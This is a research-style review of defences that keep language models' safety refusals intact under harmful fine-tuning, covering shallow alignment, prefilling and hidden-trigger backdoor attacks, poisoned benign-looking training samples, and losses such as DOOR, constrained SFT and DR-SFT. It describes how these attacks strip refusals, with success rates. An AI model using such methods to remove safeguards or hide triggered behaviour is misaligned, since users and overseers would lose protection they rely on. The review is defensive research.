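Yoon, Jeung and colleagues found in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* that preference tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals in commercial models. A filter that searches customers' data for harmful content would miss such an attack because the data contains none, so providers also need to test how the tuned model behaves.

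Some fine-tuning providers already check both the training data and the trained model. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a service that scans the training data and stops the job if it finds too much harmful content. After training, the service simulates conversations with the new model and blocks deployment if harmful replies exceed a threshold that customers can't change. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide describes tests in 13 safety categories, each with its own pass mark. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform, which no longer accepts new users.

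Setting a separate pass mark for each category of harm is a sensible precaution, because a good average could hide a serious failure in one category. Zhang and colleagues found that the fine-tuning data mainly determined the categories in which an attacked or repaired model was least safe, while the original model and the training method had only a slight effect. Providers should also run the same questions on the model before and after tuning, because the four models in these experiments differed so much at the start. Mistral gave unsafe replies to more than half of the questions before any attack.

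Behavioural tests can still miss a model that misbehaves only when a prompt contains a hidden trigger. In one of the attacks that Zhang, He and colleagues studied, a Llama model had an attack success rate of 12.4% on ordinary harmful requests and 92.7% when the trigger was present. A provider that keeps the weights can apply a repair such as TRACE to every tuned model, including those that pass the tests. It could also keep monitoring replies after deployment.

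## Can a loss be designed so that refusals are harder to remove?

A loss can make refusals harder to remove, at least when a provider controls the customer's training. In one experiment on Llama-2, a loss that limits changes to the first few tokens of each answer kept the attack success rate below 5% after harmful fine-tuning, compared with about 89% for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. There is much less evidence for losses that developers apply earlier, during safety training. Researchers have tested those mainly with jailbreak prompts, and the nearest test against harmful fine-tuning showed only partial protection.

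### Refusals that depend on the first few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025), Qi, Panda and colleagues argue that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins, which they call shallow safety alignment. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its replies to a set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained version of the model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same requests. When the researchers made its answers start with "I cannot", the rate fell to 16.4%, and with "I apologize, but I cannot", to 2.1%. The model had already learned in pretraining how refusals continue, so safety training could succeed just by making the opening more probable.

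Standard safety training methods do little to teach a model anything beyond opening with a refusal. People who write example refusals don't begin them with half of a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the harmful continuation that would earn a low reward. The later tokens of a harmful answer therefore stay about as probable as they were before safety training. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues) also found that safety training changes early token positions most and later ones very little.

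A prefilling attack exploits this gap. The attacker writes the opening of the answer and the model continues from there. The attack succeeded against Llama-2-7B-Chat 42.1% of the time with five tokens of a harmful answer prefilled, and 57.0% of the time with forty.

Harmful fine-tuning exploits it too. The safety-trained model gives the first tokens of a harmful answer very low probability, so the attacker's loss and its gradient are largest at those positions. After six steps of harmful fine-tuning, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's probabilities changed most at the start of the answer.

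### Training the model to recover

One remedy is to train refusals that begin late. Qi, Panda and colleagues took 256 harmful requests $x$, each with a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$, and trained the model to give the refusal after the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log p_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\bigr] - (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log p_\theta(y' \mid x')\bigr]$$

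In half the cases $k$ was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal. In the other half $k$ was a random number from 1 to 100. The second term trains the model on its own earlier answers $y'$ to harmless requests $x'$, so that it keeps giving them.

The table shows how the results varied with the longest harmful opening used in training.

| Longest opening in training | ASR, 5 tokens prefilled | ASR, 40 tokens | ASR, 160 tokens |
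|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery training | 42.1% | 57.0% | 47.9% |
| 5 tokens | 3.0% | 41.8% | 40.0% |
| 25 tokens | 0.9% | 15.2% | 22.7% |
| 100 tokens | 2.8% | 4.5% | 6.7% |

A model trained to recover only from short openings still failed after long ones. Training on openings of up to 100 tokens protected the model even against openings of 160 tokens, and also helped against attacks that don't supply an opening. The success rate of attacks that append a computer-generated suffix to a request fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one test set. An attack that disguises requests as code still succeeded 53.5% of the time, down from 82.5%. Scores on general knowledge, mathematics and programming hardly changed, although none of those tests measures over-refusal.

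### DOOR: a refusal term and a separate penalty

DOOR, the loss that Zhao, Cai and colleagues proposed after their analysis of DPO, combines recovery training with a penalty on the harmful answer. Let $y_s$ be the safe answer and $y_h$ the harmful one. With a constant $c$ for the relative weight of the two parts, the loss has the form

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}} = -\log p_\theta(y_s \mid x, y_{h,<k}) + c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}$$

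The penalty is negative preference optimisation (NPO), which is essentially DPO without the chosen answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_h \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid x)}\right)$$

If $\rho$ is the ratio of the harmful answer's current probability to its probability under the reference model, NPO pushes the answer's log-likelihood down with strength

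$$\frac{2\rho^\beta}{1+\rho^\beta}$$

The strength of the push against the harmful answer starts at 1. For $\beta = 0.1$, it falls to 0.77 when the answer is a hundred times less probable, and to 0.20 when its log-likelihood has dropped by 22 units. This fading is useful because a constant push, as in the unlearning loss that Jain and colleagues studied, lets training lower the loss indefinitely by making the harmful answer ever less probable, at a growing risk to the rest of the model.

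In DPO, the push towards the refusal and the push away from the harmful answer weaken together, but DOOR separates them. Suppose each answer is a single token, the refusal's score has risen by 50 units relative to the harmful answer's, and the refusal still has a probability of only 10%. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO raises the refusal's score with strength 0.0007. DOOR's supervised term raises it with strength 0.9, because this strength depends only on how far the refusal's probability is from 1.

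The two parts of DOOR also compensate for each other's weaknesses. NPO uses the log-likelihood of the whole harmful answer, summed over its tokens, so a large drop in one token's probability can meet much of the objective. If training cuts the first token's probability from 50% to 0.05%, NPO's training signal weakens by a third, even if every later token is as probable as before. ORPO's penalty, which is averaged over tokens, barely changes in that case. NPO alone could therefore produce another shallow refusal. The recovery examples counter this by training the model to refuse at later positions.

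A variant called W-DOOR gives each token of the refusal its own weight $w_t$:

$$-\sum_t w_t \log p_\theta(y_{s,t} \mid x, y_{h,<k}, y_{s,<t})$$

The weight comes from a token-level reward and is larger for tokens that matter more to the refusal. Once an answer has gone wrong, the words that turn it into a refusal matter more than the exact wording of the explanation that follows.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues compared these losses with SFT, DPO and TAR on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. They report that DOOR made the models more resistant to prefilling, suffix and multi-turn attacks, and that the token weights helped further. The comparison with SFT is especially informative because their SFT baseline also trains on answers that begin badly, so its difference from DOOR comes from the NPO penalty. The earlier experiments comparing ORPO with SFT changed both the loss and the data. The comparison with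 TAR is less useful because the TAR model had been hardened to resist misuse in biology, so its results are weak evidence of how well TAR would protect refusals in general.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues did not apply harmful fine-tuning to any of their models, so these results show only resistance to jailbreak prompts.

A developer can also make refusals deeper without a new loss. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) orders the training data in stages and compares the result with standard DPO. Across 200 unsafe answers, the staged method lowered the probability of unsafe tokens about three times as much in total. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average reduction was 9.0 with the staged method and 3.3 with standard DPO. The staged models also resisted prefilling better. DPO refusals may therefore be shallow partly because of how developers present the data, so a new loss should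 beat a well-ordered DPO run as well as a standard one.

### Do deeper refusals survive harmful fine-tuning?

The closest available test of DOOR's supervised part comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues, who attacked their recovery-trained Llama-2 with harmful fine-tuning. After ordinary SFT on a hundred harmful examples, the recovery-trained model had an ASR of 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for the original. Recovery training helped much less against data with a hidden trigger, where the ASR with the trigger present was 80.0%, compared with 90.9% for the original.

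The advantage also depended on the attack's settings. Some runs used a warm-up, which starts training with very small steps and gradually enlarges them. With a warm-up, recovery training reduced the ASR from 89.4% to 51.5% for harmful examples, but only from 44.8% to 37.0% for data that train the model to adopt a totally obedient persona. With the hidden trigger, the recovery-trained model had a slightly higher ASR than the original, 83.6% against 80.5%.

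Deeper refusals were more resistant to fine-tuning on harmless data. After both models were fine-tuned to summarise dialogues, without a warm-up, the attack success rate was 2.1% for the recovery-trained model and 23.4% for the original.

Some of this protection may come from the extra refusal data. Recovery training added 256 refused requests to a model that already refused, and the experiment did not include a model trained on the same refusals without the harmful openings. Depth is still a plausible cause, since an attacker who changes only the opening leaves the later refusals in place. But after one attack, the model gives harmful answers to more than half of the requests, so in practice it has not kept its safety training.

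### Restraining the customer's training

Constrained SFT takes the opposite approach. It leaves the safety-trained model as it is and changes the loss that a provider uses on the customer's data. For each token of the customer's answer, it compares the current model with the original, safety-trained model, $p_{\text{aligned}}$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x,y_{<t})}{p_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x,y_{<t})}\right)$$

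The constrained SFT loss is the NPO formula without the inner minus sign, applied one token at a time. NPO lowers the probability of a harmful answer, while constrained SFT raises the probability of the customer's tokens. In both, the gradient shrinks as that probability changes. The same shrinking makes DPO a weak way to teach refusals here, but in constrained SFT it limits how much a customer can change them.

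The gradient shows how the limit works. It is the ordinary SFT gradient multiplied by

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + (p_\theta/p_{\text{aligned}})^{\beta_t}}$$

The weight is 1 when the two models give the token the same probability, and it shrinks as the token's probability rises above what the safety-trained model gives it. A larger $\beta_t$ makes the weight shrink sooner.

| Rise in the token's probability | $\beta_t = 0.1$ | $\beta_t = 0.5$ | $\beta_t = 2$ |
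|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twofold | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Tenfold | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Hundredfold | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.0002 |

When $\beta_t$ is very small, the loss is almost the same as SFT. When it is very large, the loss penalises only tokens that are less probable than under the safety-trained model.

The limit mainly affects tokens to which the safety-trained model assigned a low probability, such as the opening of a harmful answer. A token that had a probability of 60% can become at most 1.67 times as likely, so its weight stays above one half even at $\beta_t = 2$. Qi, Panda and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, so the model trains almost normally on most of the customer's answer.

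The table gives the ASR of Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning on six kinds of data. For the hidden trigger, the ASR is measured with the trigger present.

| Fine-tuning data | SFT | SFT with warm-up | Constrained SFT | Constrained SFT with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Total obedience | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |
| Hidden trigger | 90.9% | 80.5% | 9.7% | 10.9% |
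| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |

The paper's main comparison is between SFT without a warm-up and constrained SFT with one. When both use a warm-up, the loss still makes a large difference for harmful data, but for harmless data the warm-up accounts for nearly all the improvement. With a warm-up, the ASR after training on dialogue summaries was 3.8% for plain SFT and 3.2% for constrained SFT, too small a difference to justify a new loss. Kwak and colleagues' work on training settings supports the same conclusion.

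Constrained SFT also needs the warm-up. At the start of training the two models are identical, so every token has a weight of 1 and the gradient is exactly that of SFT. A few large steps at this stage can remove the refusals before the limit takes effect. The warm-up keeps the first steps small, which gives the token weights time to fall.

The same loss worked on Gemma-1.1-7B, whose ASR after training on harmful examples was 1.9%, compared with 81.6% for SFT. Gemma learned school mathematics as well as it did with SFT, but Llama's accuracy was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. Adding constrained SFT to the recovery-trained Llama did not consistently improve it further.

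A further experiment on Llama supports the focus on early tokens. With $\beta_t = 0.1$ at every position, the ASR after harmful fine-tuning was 86.2%, almost as high as with SFT. With $\beta_t = 2$ at every position, the ASR was 0.5%, but accuracy on school mathematics was only 2.1%, compared with 25.5% before any fine-tuning. A strong limit over the whole answer protects refusals by preventing the model from learning the task.

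### Harmful material hidden in ordinary samples

A limit on the first five tokens works less well when the harmful material comes later. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (An, Yang et al., 2026) studied training samples that contain both ordinary task content and harmful content. Two filter models blocked far fewer of these samples than of openly harmful ones. Llama-2 trained on them with constrained SFT had an ASR between 20% and 75%, depending on the data.

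A defence then needs a way to find the harmful tokens wherever they are. The targeted penalty in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* applies at every step of the answer. An and colleagues instead compare two reference models. The positive reference is the safety-trained model, and the negative reference is a copy that they deliberately misaligned by training it on unsafe answers. If the misaligned copy assigns a token a much higher probability than the safety-trained model does, the token is probably harmful. On ordinary text, the two models should mostly agree.

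Their method, Dual-Reference SFT (DR-SFT), uses the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta}{p_+} - \eta_t\log\frac{p_\theta}{p_-}\right]\right)$$

where all the probabilities are for the customer's token $y_t$, $p_+$ comes from the positive reference and $p_-$ from the negative one. The control value $\eta_t$ is −1 when the safety-trained model finds the token at least as probable as the misaligned one does, and approaches 1 when it finds it much less probable:

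$$\eta_t = 1 - 4\min\!\left(\tfrac12,\ \frac{p_+}{p_+ + p_-}\right)$$

An and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001, which makes the method simpler than it looks. At that value the sigmoid's contribution to the gradient is almost exactly one half throughout training, so the gradient is that of SFT with each token multiplied by

$$w_t \approx \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{2p_+}{p_+ + p_-}\right)$$

For example, a token with probability 0.3 under the safety-trained model and 0.2 under the misaligned one gets full weight, while a token with probabilities 0.01 and 0.5 gets a weight of 0.04. Because the weight is never negative, the loss never makes a harmful token less probable. The model only learns less from that token, although An and colleagues describe the loss as suppressing unsafe content. The contrast between the reference models sets the weights, whereas the contrastive term in ORPO or DPO lowers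 the probability of the rejected answer.

### What the second reference model gains

DR-SFT did well against openly harmful data. Averaged over Llama-2, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B, the attack success rate on one harmful dataset was 2.6%, compared with 91.5% for SFT. On another harmful dataset, it was 13.4%, compared with 63.5% for SFT.

Hidden harmful material was more difficult. The table gives the ASR for three combinations of ordinary and harmful data.

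| Model | Ordinary task, harmful set | SFT | Constrained SFT | DR-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Mathematics, HEx-PHI | 42.2% | 20.3% | 1.3% |
| | Mathematics, BeaverTails | 37.7% | 22.1% | 2.9% |
| | Summaries, HEx-PHI | 77.2% | 74.7% | 48.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics, HEx-PHI | 81.2% | 51.8% | 33.3% |
| | Mathematics, BeaverTails | 54.5% | 48.7% | 26.5% |
| | Summaries, HEx-PHI | 83.3% | 74.1% | 40.9% |
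| Gemma-3-4B | Mathematics, HEx-PHI | 91.5% | 51.8% | 42.0% |
| | Mathematics, BeaverTails | 59.7% | 50.7% | 19.0% |
| | Summaries, HEx-PHI | 90.0% | 82.7% | 75.4% |

DR-SFT had the lowest ASR every time, but it brought the rate below 5% only for Llama on mathematics. For Gemma on summaries, it cut the rate by less than a fifth. When hidden material made up a small share of the data, the method weakened the attack but did not stop it. With 1% of samples affected, Qwen's ASR was 16.3% with DR-SFT and 31.8% with SFT.

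Shallow alignment may explain some of these failures. An and colleagues show that the warning signal from their two reference models is strongest in the early tokens of a harmful answer. After that, a shallowly aligned model continues the answer much as a misaligned one would, so the signal weakens and the later tokens get nearly full weight. If so, DR-SFT would work better with a positive reference that had also learned to refuse at later positions, for example through recovery training, but nobody has tested that combination.

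The baseline was also weaker than it needed to be. An and colleagues used a warm-up only for Gemma, reasoning that a test should approximate the attacker's worst case, but in a fine-tuning service the provider chooses the training schedule. When they added a warm-up to constrained SFT on Llama, the ASR after openly harmful training fell from 25.2% to 6.1%, much closer to DR-SFT's 2.1%. The paper describes the warm-up as making the attack stronger, although these figures show that it made the attack weaker. The fairest comparison in the table is on Gemma, where both methods had a warm-up and DR-SFT's advantage ranges from 7 to 32 points.

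In another experiment, An and colleagues combined the hidden material with examples of refusals, so that the model misbehaved only when a harmful request accompanied an ordinary task question. The ASR was below 2% for every method when the harmful request appeared alone. When the task question was added, the ASR was between 20% and 49% for DR-SFT and between 64% and 81% for constrained SFT. A provider that tested only plain harmful requests would have judged all these models safe.

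### Costs and blind spots

DR-SFT adds little computation. On four powerful processors, training the misaligned copy of Qwen took 62 seconds, and computing both reference models' probabilities for about 8,000 mathematics samples took 52 seconds. The provider can store those probabilities, so neither reference model has to run during the customer's training. But the provider has to create the misaligned copy, which readily gives harmful answers, and should delete it or guard it closely.

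DR-SFT makes the customer's model perform slightly worse. With hidden material in the data, summary scores were 1 to 3 points lower than with SFT. Accuracy on school mathematics changed by between −4.1 and +1.1 points. Safety after purely harmless training improved unevenly. After training on clean dialogue summaries, DR-SFT reduced ASR from 22.1% to 2.1% for Llama, but only from 20.5% to 14.2% for Qwen.

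DR-SFT can detect only the kinds of harm that its negative reference has learned. An and colleagues trained the negative reference on 2,500 unsafe answers. Reducing the number to 500 made little difference, but reducing it to 250 raised the ASR on BeaverTails from 14.3% to 19.8%. The answers came from PKU-SafeRLHF, whose categories of harm overlap heavily with those of BeaverTails, including drugs, discrimination, animal abuse and violations of privacy. The experiments therefore don't show how well DR-SFT handles kinds of harm missing from the negative reference's training data.

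If the two reference models agree on a harmful token, the contrast disappears. DR-SFT then reduces to constrained SFT, as An and colleagues say, but with $\beta_t = 0.002$ at every position. In practice, this is ordinary SFT with no protection, since even a uniform value of 0.1 left the ASR at 86.2% in the earlier experiment on Llama-2.

### Where the provider's control ends

Constrained SFT and DR-SFT modify the customer's updates but add nothing to the released weights that would resist ordinary SFT. They therefore protect a model only while the provider runs the training, as does a warm-up.

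DOOR and recovery training change the weights before release, so in principle they could protect an open model. But an ASR of 55.2% after a hundred harmful examples suggests that deeper refusals alone won't be enough, and the NPO penalty has not been tested this way. Defences that simulate attacks during safety training, such as TAR and AntiDote, target this problem directly. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) describes AntiDote as training a model against a second network that generates harmful LoRA add-ons. The model must keep preferring safe answers with the add-ons in place. The paper also finds that defences against malicious fine-tuning erode as training continues.
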